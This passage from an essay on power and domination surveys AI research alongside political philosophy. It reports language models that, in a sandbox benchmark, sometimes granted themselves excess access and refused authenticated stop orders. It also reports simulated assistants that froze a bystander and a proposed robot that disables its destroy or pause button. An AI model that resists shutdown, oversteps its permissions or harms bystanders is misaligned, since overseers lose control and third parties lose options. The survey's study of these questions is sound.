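Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training had the same tendency. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to invite disempowering answers and sampled up to 32 answers to each. They then selected among the answers using a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. This selection barely changed how common disempowering answers were. On this evidence, Anthropic's training neither pushed Claude towards such answers nor reliably discouraged them.

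Lukes counts an unintended effect as power only if somebody could have foreseen it and acted differently. The study makes it hard for Anthropic to claim it could not foresee these effects. Anthropic is now like the newly arrived miller after someone has shown him the gardens, and what it does next will be better evidence of how indifferent it is than the original rates are.

Those rates are rough. To check the classifier, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. One level may be the difference between "moderate" and "severe", which matters when severe cases are so rare. In another check, the initial screening discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate or severe for some type of distortion. The results also come from one company's product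 during one week in December, and other chatbots may attract different people and answer them differently.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was gradual except for a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not tell whether the new models contributed to the rise, users became more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people started leaving ratings.

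The study's evidence is weakest on lasting effects. It analyses each conversation in isolation, so it cannot show whether someone who asked Claude to write one difficult message wrote the next one herself or stopped trusting her own judgment. If a user regretted a message a month later, her regret would appear in the data only if she returned to the same conversation to express it. The study also has no comparison group of people who took the same problem to a friend, who might have called the boyfriend toxic too. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that follow users across many conversations, and randomised trials. They cite two existing trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. A person's judgment could deteriorate without any change in her well-being, so those trials do not show whether sustained use weakens judgment.

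## Simulated agents that reduce other people's options

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a machine that could kill people without wishing them any harm. An AI need not hate or love you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it were capable enough, it would turn the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and paperclip factories, with the same indifference the miller shows the gardens.

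A machine with such a harmless goal might still have reasons to seek control beyond its factory. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep running and to acquire resources. A machine can't make paperclips after somebody switches it off, and it can make more of them if it has more steel. Resources and continued operation are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the claim that very different agents would pursue the same instrumental goals. Sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell replied that people who expect this are projecting human ambitions onto machines.

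### The robot in the hallway

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have, without assuming anything about a machine's temperament.

They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes choices over time. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, which is the reward for being in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would bring the agent more reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

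Turner and colleagues then define the agent's power in a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, and V* is the total discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards by acting optimally for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore how well the agent could do, on average, across all the goals it might have.

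Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a storeroom that it can never leave. The right door leads to a lobby with three more rooms, and the robot can enter any one of them but then can't leave it. Each room has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the storeroom, the robot gets that room's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER there is 1/2. In the lobby, it can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its POWER there is 3/4.

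For a very patient robot, only the room where it ends up matters. It should go left if the storeroom has the highest reward of the four rooms, and right otherwise. Since each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, going right is best in three cases out of four. For an impatient robot, only the next step matters, so the choice is between the storeroom and the lobby itself, and each is better half the time.

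Counting gives the same answer without any random draw. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10 can be placed in the four rooms in 24 different orders. The 10 is in the storeroom in six of them and somewhere on the right in the other eighteen.

Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this count. It applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time in a world with finitely many states, and it compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent could settle into. The theorem requires that swapping some states in pairs turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and that neither set shares a state with any outcome outside the two sets that could be best for some goal. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an outcome that could be best for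 some goal and has no counterpart in the smaller set, then for some rewards, strictly more rearrangements favour the larger set. The hallway meets these conditions because the storeroom can be swapped with any of the three rooms on the right.

Being switched off resembles the storeroom, since it is a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could settle into several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, without its usual score. A player who goes left meets a ghost and stays on the "game over" screen for ever, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

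However, the choice that gives an agent more POWER is not always the one most likely to be best. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent has a POWER of 3/4 if it goes north and 2/3 if it goes north-east, but going north-east is best with probability 2/3. Going north keeps three final outcomes open instead of two, but north-east is a shorter route to two of those three.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

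POWER measures "power to" rather than power over others, because its formula has no term for what happens to anyone else. The agent in the hallway is alone, and a robot alone on the Moon could have a great deal of POWER. The formula can also overstate an agent's power. Some choice of lottery ticket would make you rich, so by this formula you have the power to win, even if you don't know which ticket to choose. Turner and colleagues therefore add a version based on the best policy the agent knows about. The same correction would avoid crediting the man in the garden with the power to send his neighbour indoors, since he had no idea that he could.

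In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner et al. conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But they say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others.

Scarcity is one reason an agent's choices can reduce other people's options. Imagine that a neighbour can also reach the three rooms on the right. If each room can hold any number of occupants, the robot's choice doesn't affect the neighbour's options, and his POWER remains 3/4. If each room holds only one occupant and the robot gets there first, the neighbour has two rooms left to choose from and his POWER falls to 2/3, even if the robot doesn't know he exists.

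In *Generalizing POWER to Multi-Agent Games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Turner considered constant-sum games, where scarcity is total because the players' results always add up to the same amount. They defined a player's POWER as the best result that player could get on average, given how the others play. This is at least as good as the player's actual result, so the players' POWERs add up to at least the fixed amount, and to exactly that amount when nobody could do better by changing only their own play. If play moves between two situations where that condition holds, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. Most dealings between people are not constant-sum, so this is a limiting case.

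Indifference can also make matters worse for the weaker party. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024), which measures one player's power over another directly, includes a "Lutheran Game" in which God chooses between two options that matter to Man but not to God. God has total potential power over Man. Man has none over God, both because Man has nothing to choose and because God is indifferent. The gardeners would have a similar problem with a miller who wanted nothing they could give or withhold.

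### Which goals do real systems have?

The hallway count treats every arrangement of rewards alike, whereas designers choose rewards with a purpose. It therefore does not imply that a real AI has a three-in-four chance of seeking power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are selected at random, and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires or keep more choices open later. He finds no bias towards the other goals Bostrom predicted, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he did find support the prediction of a catastrophe weakly at best.

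David Thorstad goes further in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, arguing that such theorems do not establish that artificial agents would disempower humanity. The hallway example suggests why a further argument is needed. The robot keeps its options open by walking through a door, and it takes nothing from anybody. The argument about the paperclip machine must also assume that the options are scarce, that people are using them, and that the machine could overcome their resistance.

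Another objection is that real systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly answers it by extending the result to agents whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting, such as the reward function. These include any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, even if it does not choose the best outcome.

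A trained system may not pursue its reward at all, however. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, published the same year, Turner warned against assuming that they do. Rewards in training strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so the system may come to aim at something else. A child whose parents praise her for eating vegetables may grow up to love vegetables, or praise, or neither. If Turner is right, a theorem about what most reward functions favour is little help in predicting how a particular trained model will behave until someone finds out what that model pursues.

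### Seven models as system administrators

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether language models seek power by putting seven of them in charge of a Linux computer in a sandbox. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and their makers have since released more capable models. The paper defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task requires. In one task, the model had to create a user called "auditor" who could only read log files. It would count as seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted access to the machine.

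Each of the seven models worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. In one condition, the instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In another, they included a notice that somebody would review its work for shortcuts. The third condition included both messages, and the fourth included neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models, then judged the logs.

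It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those verdicts. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.03% and GPT-5.2 at 1.54%. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of Gemini's score to hallucination. Gemini could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began one on its own after guessing its instructions.

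The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate of flagged tasks. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% with no message, but these are only seven and fourteen tasks. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, openly stating that it was doing so to get above the limit. Task difficulty had a larger effect on the overall rate. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer.

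These low rates do not include refusals to stop when ordered. During the runs, the researchers sent security alerts that ordered the model to abandon its task and included a code mentioned in its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of the alerts, on the grounds that they came as user messages and that an attacker might have stolen the code. The researchers could not send Claude a system message mid-conversation.

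Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. This has some merit, since anyone who got hold of the code could hijack a system that always obeyed it. But a sensible reason for refusing doesn't help an operator who urgently needs to stop the machine.

The benchmark has other limits. Human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, so the judge may have missed some cases. When the researchers told a model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, but spontaneous power-seeking could be much subtler. The sandbox also contained no outsiders like Hugging Face whose affairs a model could disrupt. Like POWER, the benchmark therefore measures how an agent extends its own abilities but cannot show how this harms anyone else.

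### The assistant and the bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added the missing person and measured his influence by his empowerment, which in machine learning means how much an agent's actions can affect its future situation. Roughly, it is how much you learn about where someone will end up from knowing what he does now. His empowerment is 2 bits if he picks at random among four moves that each lead to a different square, and 0 if he ends up on the same square whatever he does.

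The simulations took place on small grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walked towards their own goals, and each goal reappeared elsewhere once its owner reached it. An assistant learned to help the user either by maximising her empowerment or by inferring where she was going and helping her get there. Neither objective gave any weight to what happened to the bystander.

Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered if he has less empowerment over the whole run than he would with an assistant that moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and found disempowerment in the following shares of them:

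| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box got in the bystander's way less often, and Yang and colleagues suspect this was because it had more ways to help the user. The assistant's objective made the biggest difference when it could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. They suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated his movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected him to move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

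Two equally indifferent assistants with the same abilities can therefore do very different amounts of harm, even though both could freeze the bystander in every layout. The number of layouts in which he lost influence measures how often the assistant used its power against him, not how often it had that power. In the other 73 layouts, the assistant could still have frozen him, so he was in much the same position as the blacksmith with the kind owner.

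The assistants got in the bystander's way without planning to. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another moved boxes to make a narrow passage and then stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began in a corner with a box blocking his way out. The assistant didn't move the box, because the user never needed to go there.

Whether this last assistant harmed the bystander depends on which assistant it is compared with. The bystander did worse than he would have with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but no worse than with an assistant that did nothing. Lukes might still see power here, as he did in U.S. Steel's silence, if somebody could have foreseen the effect.

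Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which help for the user must leave the bystander worse off. They call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least some amount δ. Let η stand, roughly, for how many more such actions the assistant takes than the random one, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. He loses overall if:

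η × δ > ε

For example, if the bystander loses 0.2 bits in each of ten extra trade-offs, his total loss of 2 bits would outweigh other benefits of 1.5 bits. This simple arithmetic explains why the layout alone does not decide the result. A narrow doorway harms the bystander only if the assistant keeps blocking it.

The percentages in the table do not estimate how often an office assistant would harm the user's colleagues. The grids had only 25 squares, and the program that generated them was designed to put boxes next to the user's starting position, so the three often had to share a narrow space. The simulated bystander also follows a fixed path-finding rule, whereas a real colleague who kept finding the meeting room booked could complain to the user.

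The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased his empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the other 48%. It also significantly reduced the user's reward for reaching her goals, while the bystander's reward rose. The paper does not report her average loss, so it is hard to tell whether it was large. Someone who pays for a personal assistant may not want it to help strangers at their expense. Yang and colleagues do not settle how much weight each person should have.

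### Making human power the goal

Adding up empowerment also means that a large gain for the user can cancel out the bystander's loss of every choice he had. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making human power the AI's whole objective, but combining different people's power in a way that resists such trade-offs.

For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that she would reach it if she tried, without guessing which goal she wants. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get a number X, and her power is the base-2 logarithm of X. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives more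 weight to options that people can rely on.

The AI adds up 1/X for everyone, where X measures a person's options, and tries to keep the total low. Suppose the user and the bystander have two options each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI left the bystander with only one option and gave the user sixteen, the total would rise to 1 + 1/16, and it would stay above 1 however many options the user got. The same exchange would raise a plain sum of bits, because the user gains three bits and the bystander loses one. This aversion to inequality also usually makes the AI divide resources equally between two people, unless a person's power rises so steeply with resources that concentrating them produces much more power overall.

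The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the total is 1.5. Taking away one person's last choice and giving the others five options each lowers it to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the AI would prefer to do it. In a later version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the general condition. The AI adds up 1/X raised to a power ξ, and no gain to k other people who start with two options each can make up for the loss of one person's last choice if:

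k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, as in the original proposal, this protects a person against only one other. Protecting her against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. But as ξ rises, the AI gives more weight to whoever has the least power, until it gives almost none to anyone else.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version on a grid with one robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it did not know where the person wanted to go. This is an encouraging sign of helpfulness, but an experiment with one person cannot test an aversion to inequality.

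Some of the behaviour they predict is less welcome. For example, the AI would decide how many options people can cope with. In a simple case, it would offer a person about e^β − 1 options, where β is its estimate of how rational that person is. That gives about nineteen options at β = 3 and about two at β = 1. The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make it harder for them to reach their goals. And if its model of the world overstated the effect of its actions on human power, it might wrongly conclude that it had increased that power.

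Heitzig and Potham also say that they have not studied people's ability to influence one another's power. Their formula partly accounts for the blacksmith's owner. In the 2026 version, the AI averages a person's chances over all the goals that other people might have. If one in a hundred of the owner's possible goals would lead him to stop the blacksmith from leaving, the blacksmith's chance of leaving falls by about 1%. An AI that maximised this measure would therefore gain very little by removing the owner's legal right to the blacksmith, although that right is what republicans object to.

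The AI's own power does not count in the total either. Heitzig and Potham recognise that it might inadvertently become more powerful than the people it serves, perhaps by making discoveries that only it can understand. Whether people could then stop it would depend partly on how much it helped them. In one example, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. It generally disables the destroy button, because people who pressed it would permanently lose the robot's help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it estimates that people are too likely to press it or would lose too much power while the robot was paused.

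Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would do such things only when they increased total human power as the formula measures it, so it is unclear whether these actions are undesirable. But Sparrow's objection to the friendly superintelligence applies here too. The more people relied on this robot, the more reason it would have to disable the pause button. People could not then make it stop, even though its only aim was to give them power.

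## A tenant evicted with no one to blame

On the simulated grids, the bystander lost options because an assistant got in his way. The political theorist Iris Marion Young described a woman who may lose her home even though no particular person is blocking her.

In the lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her run-down apartment building in the city and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a place nearer the mall. An agent listens to her needs and goes out of his way to help, but the few apartments near her work cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Most of the suburban apartments she can afford are on the far side of the city, so she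 uses her savings as a down payment on a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, where she would sleep on a fold-out bed in the living room. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords typically require. She no longer has the money, and she may soon be homeless.

Young used the story again in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which she left unfinished, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, retells it and stresses that the landlords and agents obeyed the law and treated Sandy decently. In the lecture, Sandy puts up with a good deal of "pettiness" at work, but her employer did not sell the building or set the rents.

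### An injustice without a culprit

Young calls Sandy's situation an injustice because the housing shortage behind it has social causes. A shortage of decent, cheap apartments is predictable in an American city with a healthy economy and no large-scale investment in non-profit housing, so Young denies that Sandy's situation is bad luck, like a lightning strike. She also denies that Sandy is to blame, since Sandy works steadily and looks after her children.

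She calls it a structural injustice, meaning a harm that many people help produce, mostly by following accepted rules. Young professionals want to move back from the suburbs, which gives investors a reason to finance conversions and owners a reason to sell. Highways and rail lines that planners laid out long ago limit where a tenant can live and still get to work. Even Sandy contributes a little, because she and many others prefer the suburbs, and this preference draws shops and good schools there and away from the city neighbourhoods she is avoiding.

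Nobody in this process intends to make Sandy homeless, and Young thinks many of them regret such results, but their regret does little for her. A condominium buyer who cares about Sandy probably can't save her building by not buying, because somebody else will buy the apartment. The miller, by contrast, can act on his concern for the gardens by waiting for a wet week before he shuts the gate.

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Young defined domination as living under others who can determine the conditions of your actions, either directly or "by virtue of the structural consequences of their actions", when you cannot do the same to them. This definition covers Sandy because home buyers, developers and zoning boards together determine where she can live, and she has no comparable effect on them. But it refers to domination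 by other people, so it does not count the housing market itself as dominating her.

Young thinks the usual way of assigning responsibility fails here. It traces a harm to somebody's action, often to punish him or make him pay compensation, and usually clears everybody else. This works for a landlord who lets his building decay or a bank that refuses to lend in certain neighbourhoods, but works badly for the owner who sold Sandy's building, because he had no legal or customary duty to find her another home.

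She proposes "political responsibility" instead, which belongs to everyone who takes part in the process, including Sandy, and concerns what they do next. Each should join with others to change how the city provides housing, but has a good deal of freedom in how to do it. Sandy can therefore ask buyers, lenders and planners to campaign with her for more affordable apartments, but not to pay her damages.

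One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answers that responsibility is greater where the injustice is worse, and also depends on a person's connection to it, power, privilege and interest in change. The head of a zoning board, for example, can do more than a renter. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but if each person may choose how to help, Sandy will find it hard to show that any of them has failed her.

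### Can a market be a master?

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master". On this view, laws, markets and customs may give a master his power but cannot themselves dominate anyone.

This view has the odd result that Sandy has one fewer person dominating her after her eviction, even if she ends up sleeping in her car. While she had a lease, her landlord could end it, and moving was expensive for her, so he dominated her to the extent that tenancy law left him unchecked. After the eviction, no landlord has that power over her. Any of them can turn her away, but none can keep her out of all the other apartments in the city.

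Pettit can accept this and still hold that Sandy has a complaint. He argues in his 2026 draft that an injustice can justify a complaint even when there is no offender. The complaint may go to a bystander who can put things right, which in politics is usually the state. One of his examples is a new technology that makes people's hard-earned skills worthless. The state should help them partly because people in need are easy to dominate. A landlord who knew that Sandy had nowhere else to go could add terms to the lease that no other tenant would accept. On Pettit's view, she can demand that the state protect tenants better and help her afford a home. Like Young, he warns against looking for somebody to blame when the institutions need rebuilding.

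Some republicans think this account starts too late. The nineteenth-century American writers whom Alex Gourevitch calls labor republicans complained that workers without land or tools could not work "without giving [themselves] a boss". A man looking for a job has no boss yet, but he has to accept one, and no particular boss is the reason. Sandy likewise has to accept some landlord before any landlord has power over her. On this view she can demand a way of living that doesn't depend on a private landlord, not just protection from a bad one. Bryan, in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, observes that such claims leave unclear what it takes to have "no reasonable alternative". It would be hard to say, for example, whether Sandy had a reasonable alternative if she could move in with a sister two hours away.

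William Clare Roberts finds in Karl Marx the stronger claim that market forces themselves dominate people. A producer's judgment counts for little, much as a slave's does, because he must make whatever is most profitable or lose his place to those who do, just as the slave depends on his master's will. He can challenge his competitors by selling something better or cheaper, but this only sustains the market.

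The market then dominates Sandy's former landlord as well as Sandy. If he had kept his old building and charged low rents, he might have fallen behind owners who sold or renovated. This usefully corrects the idea that he could do whatever he liked, but it hides an important difference between them, since the developer paid him for the building while she had nowhere to go. It also leaves her with nobody to complain to, because a market isn't an agent. She would have to take her demand for a different way of providing housing to people who could bring it about, including the legislators to whom Pettit already sends her.

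Hasan, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Gädeke thinks that one person can dominate another only against a background of unequal status, and that this background can itself dominate people. For both, domination is chiefly about who counts. A woman may avoid every man who could control her and still live in a society that tells her what she must do without listening to her. Nobody has to organise this. Ordinary white people in the American South kept racial segregation going as parents, teachers and salesmen, without any central plan.

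On Gädeke's account, the treatment of tenants matters more in Sandy's case than the shortage of apartments. Suppose those at her city's planning meetings take homeowners seriously but treat renters as people passing through. The norms behind this would dominate her even while she had a lease and a kind landlord. She could demand an equal hearing from the officials and from the neighbours who sustain those norms. But if renters already had an equal voice and the city was still short of apartments, Sandy would apparently have no complaint of domination on this account, though she might have one of another kind.

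### Where the power comes from and where it lies

Pettit and Lovett's usual answer to such examples is that people dominate through norms and institutions. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, argues that this runs together two separate matters. The source of domination is where the power comes from, which may be a person's own strength or weapons, or a social institution. The site is where the unchecked power lies. It may lie in the dealings between two people or in the making of the rules under which they deal. Blunt gives an example of each combination:

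| Source | Unchecked power in dealings between people | Unchecked power over the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A lone gunman | A gunman whose accomplice holds him to his own rule |
| Social | Slavery | A discriminatory state that applies its published laws impartially |

In one example, a gunman tells a passer-by to choose between his money and his life, and an accomplice will hit the gunman if he shoots someone who has paid. The victim knows the rule, and the gunman can't change his mind. But Blunt thinks the victim still suffers domination, because he had no say in the rule. Blunt makes the same point against Lovett's earlier view that apartheid under strict, public rules might not be domination.

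People who merely apply such rules have a different role. Blunt imagines a state that bars members of minority churches from its best universities. An admissions officer who must reject a student under this rule is an "agent of domination" because she supports the system. She would be a "dominating agent" only if she could decide whom to admit.

This helps sort out the people Sandy meets. A clerk who can't waive the deposit is at most an agent of domination, while an owner who could waive it has some power himself. The people who write the city's housing laws have power over the rules. Whether they dominate Sandy depends on whether people like her can effectively contest those laws. She can presumably vote, so her claim to be dominated is weaker than that of a black South African under apartheid. On Blunt's account, she can demand that whoever makes the rules give her a real say in them.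 The account fits deposits and zoning better than rents, which nobody enacted and which result from thousands of separate bargains.

Blunt's final definition still requires an agent who shapes the system. Lovett had supported the agent-only view with a story about an island where all the slaveholders have a change of heart and sail away overnight. Slavery is still legal there, but nobody is left to dominate anyone. Blunt imagines a lawgiver who imposes apartheid and then dies, leaving machines to enforce it. The machines have no will, nobody can reprogram them, and the privileged group can't change the rules. Blunt tentatively suggests that this might be "pure" systemic domination.

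The two stories differ in enforcement as well as in the presence of a master. On Lovett's island nobody enforces the law any more, so the former slaves can ignore it, while the subjects of Blunt's machines can't. Lovett's example therefore shows that a law without enforcement doesn't dominate anyone, but it leaves open whether enforcement needs an agent.

### The crowd that could stop you

A defender of the agent-only view might argue that the city's landlords dominate Sandy as a group, because together they could shut her out of every apartment. But for any person at any time, some coalition of others could stop her from doing a given thing. Keith Dowding calls this the "coalition problem", and Kolodny's worry that other people might always band together against you is a version of it. Twenty neighbours can form over a million different groups, many of which could keep you from leaving your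 house. If every such group dominates you, then everybody is dominated all the time, and it makes little sense to complain of domination as an injustice.

Christian List and Pettit answered in 2011 that a group dominates only if it is an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions that its members are organised to act on. Students in a lecture hall don't dominate their professor as a group, even if they all dislike him and could drive him out if they all tried. They would be much closer to dominating him if they had agreed to drive him out after one more surprise quiz.

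Simpson (2017) replied that republicans can't accept such a strict test. They say that citizens are free only if the people can resist their government, yet protesters who fill the streets after an outrage have often agreed on nothing beforehand. Simpson calls people who can act together in this way a team. An unorganised people strong enough to control a state is also strong enough to crush any one of its own members. He concludes that either the state or the people will dominate individuals, so republican freedom is impossible.

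Lovett answers that the only possible teams that matter are latent teams, groups whose members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to, because of their particular circumstances. The students are not a latent team, since anyone who charged the lectern would have no reason to expect others to follow. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because everyone in the room knows that if a diner tells him to leave, the staff and the other diners will probably back the diner up.

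Pettit now takes a similar view. In his example, you enter a café full of hostile racists, and they dominate you if each knows that the others would support him in throwing you out. Pettit used to hold that a group could dominate people only if it could make plans for an open range of situations, as a local council can. He now includes teams that only carry out ready-made plans, such as lifeguards on a beach, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who could go in.

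This reply weakens Simpson's dilemma. People may be ready to rise against a government that cancels an election without being ready to run a neighbour out of town, so the power to resist the state need not be a latent power over everybody. But where most citizens share a prejudice, they may be ready to do both. The dilemma then describes a real danger to minorities, but not to every citizen.

Pettit's condition about knowledge, under which the newly arrived miller doesn't dominate anyone, is harder to accept here. Suppose every customer in the café would gladly help to throw you out, but each believes he is the only racist there. By that condition they don't dominate you yet, though Pettit grants Kolodny that people will probably discover such a power. One loud remark could lead the customers to act together, so you have good reason to be afraid before anyone speaks.

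Sandy's landlords don't seem to be a team even in this wider sense. According to Pettit, members of a team play their parts only if they expect the others to do so. Each landlord would probably ask for a deposit whatever the others did, because he wants security against unpaid rent. If the landlords instead shared a blacklist, and each refused anyone on it because he expected the rest to do the same, they would be a group with power over the tenants listed. A listed tenant could demand that the landlords remove her name or that a court make them do so.

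Lovett's solution also brings the agent-only view closer to its rivals, because one has to know a society's norms to find out which groups can dominate whom. The homeless man faces a latent team and the professor doesn't, largely because of what people think about homeless men and professors. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that Gädeke's theory escapes some of Kolodny's objections because it doesn't count every possible interference by any agent as domination. This is an advantage, but Lovett gets much the same result while keeping people as the dominators and using norms to explain why they can act together.

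### Working for an algorithm

Workers managed by software are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Yanis Varoufakis (2023) on warehouses and delivery companies where algorithms have replaced human managers. The software assigns work, generates efficiency standards, and dismisses workers who fall short of them or cuts their hours. The workers typically have no way to contest its decisions.

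Suppose a warehouse worker stops to help a colleague who has fallen. The software records her as idle and cancels her Friday shift. Her supervisor saw what happened but can't change her score, so in Blunt's terms he is an agent of domination. This leaves the question of who the dominating agent is.

Pettit and Lovett can identify the company as the dominator. It chose the software and can change the targets, restore the shift or switch the system off. Its managers may never have heard of this worker, but they know that they can cut anybody's hours, which seems to be all the knowledge Pettit requires. It is less clear whether the software is also a dominator. A program with a ready response to each of a limited set of situations might pass Pettit's undemanding test for being an agent. But he also requires a dominator to be aware of its power, and it is doubtful that a scheduling program is.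 There is little need to settle this as long as the company can overrule the software.

The answer changes if nobody can overrule the program. Imagine that the company's owner has died and the software goes on assigning shifts and docking pay, with nobody able to alter it or turn it off. This is a smaller version of Blunt's apartheid of machines. If the software isn't an agent, Pettit and Lovett have to say that the worker no longer has a master. Yet she works under the same rules as the day before and has even less chance of changing them. Here it seems better to say that a system can dominate without an agent.

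In actual warehouses, though, somebody can usually switch the software off. Calling the algorithm the master would let that person avoid the worker's complaint. The worker can demand that the company let her appeal to a human with the authority to restore her shift, which would check the company's power over her.

An appeal would not help much if the targets themselves were the problem. Suppose every warehouse in the region uses similar software, because any company that set easier targets would lose its contracts to a cheaper competitor. The worker could not escape the targets by changing employers, and a sympathetic manager could not relax them for long. Marx's account, as Roberts reads it, explains her situation better than an account of one company's power. But people would still have to provide the remedy, probably by passing a law that limited the targets in every warehouse at once.

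## Gradual disempowerment by AI that nobody directs against people

Sandy could do nothing about the rents in her city, but the mall still needed somebody at the till, shops depended partly on her spending, and politicians wanted her vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI could supply most of what institutions now get from people, those institutions would slowly stop serving people, even if nobody wanted this.

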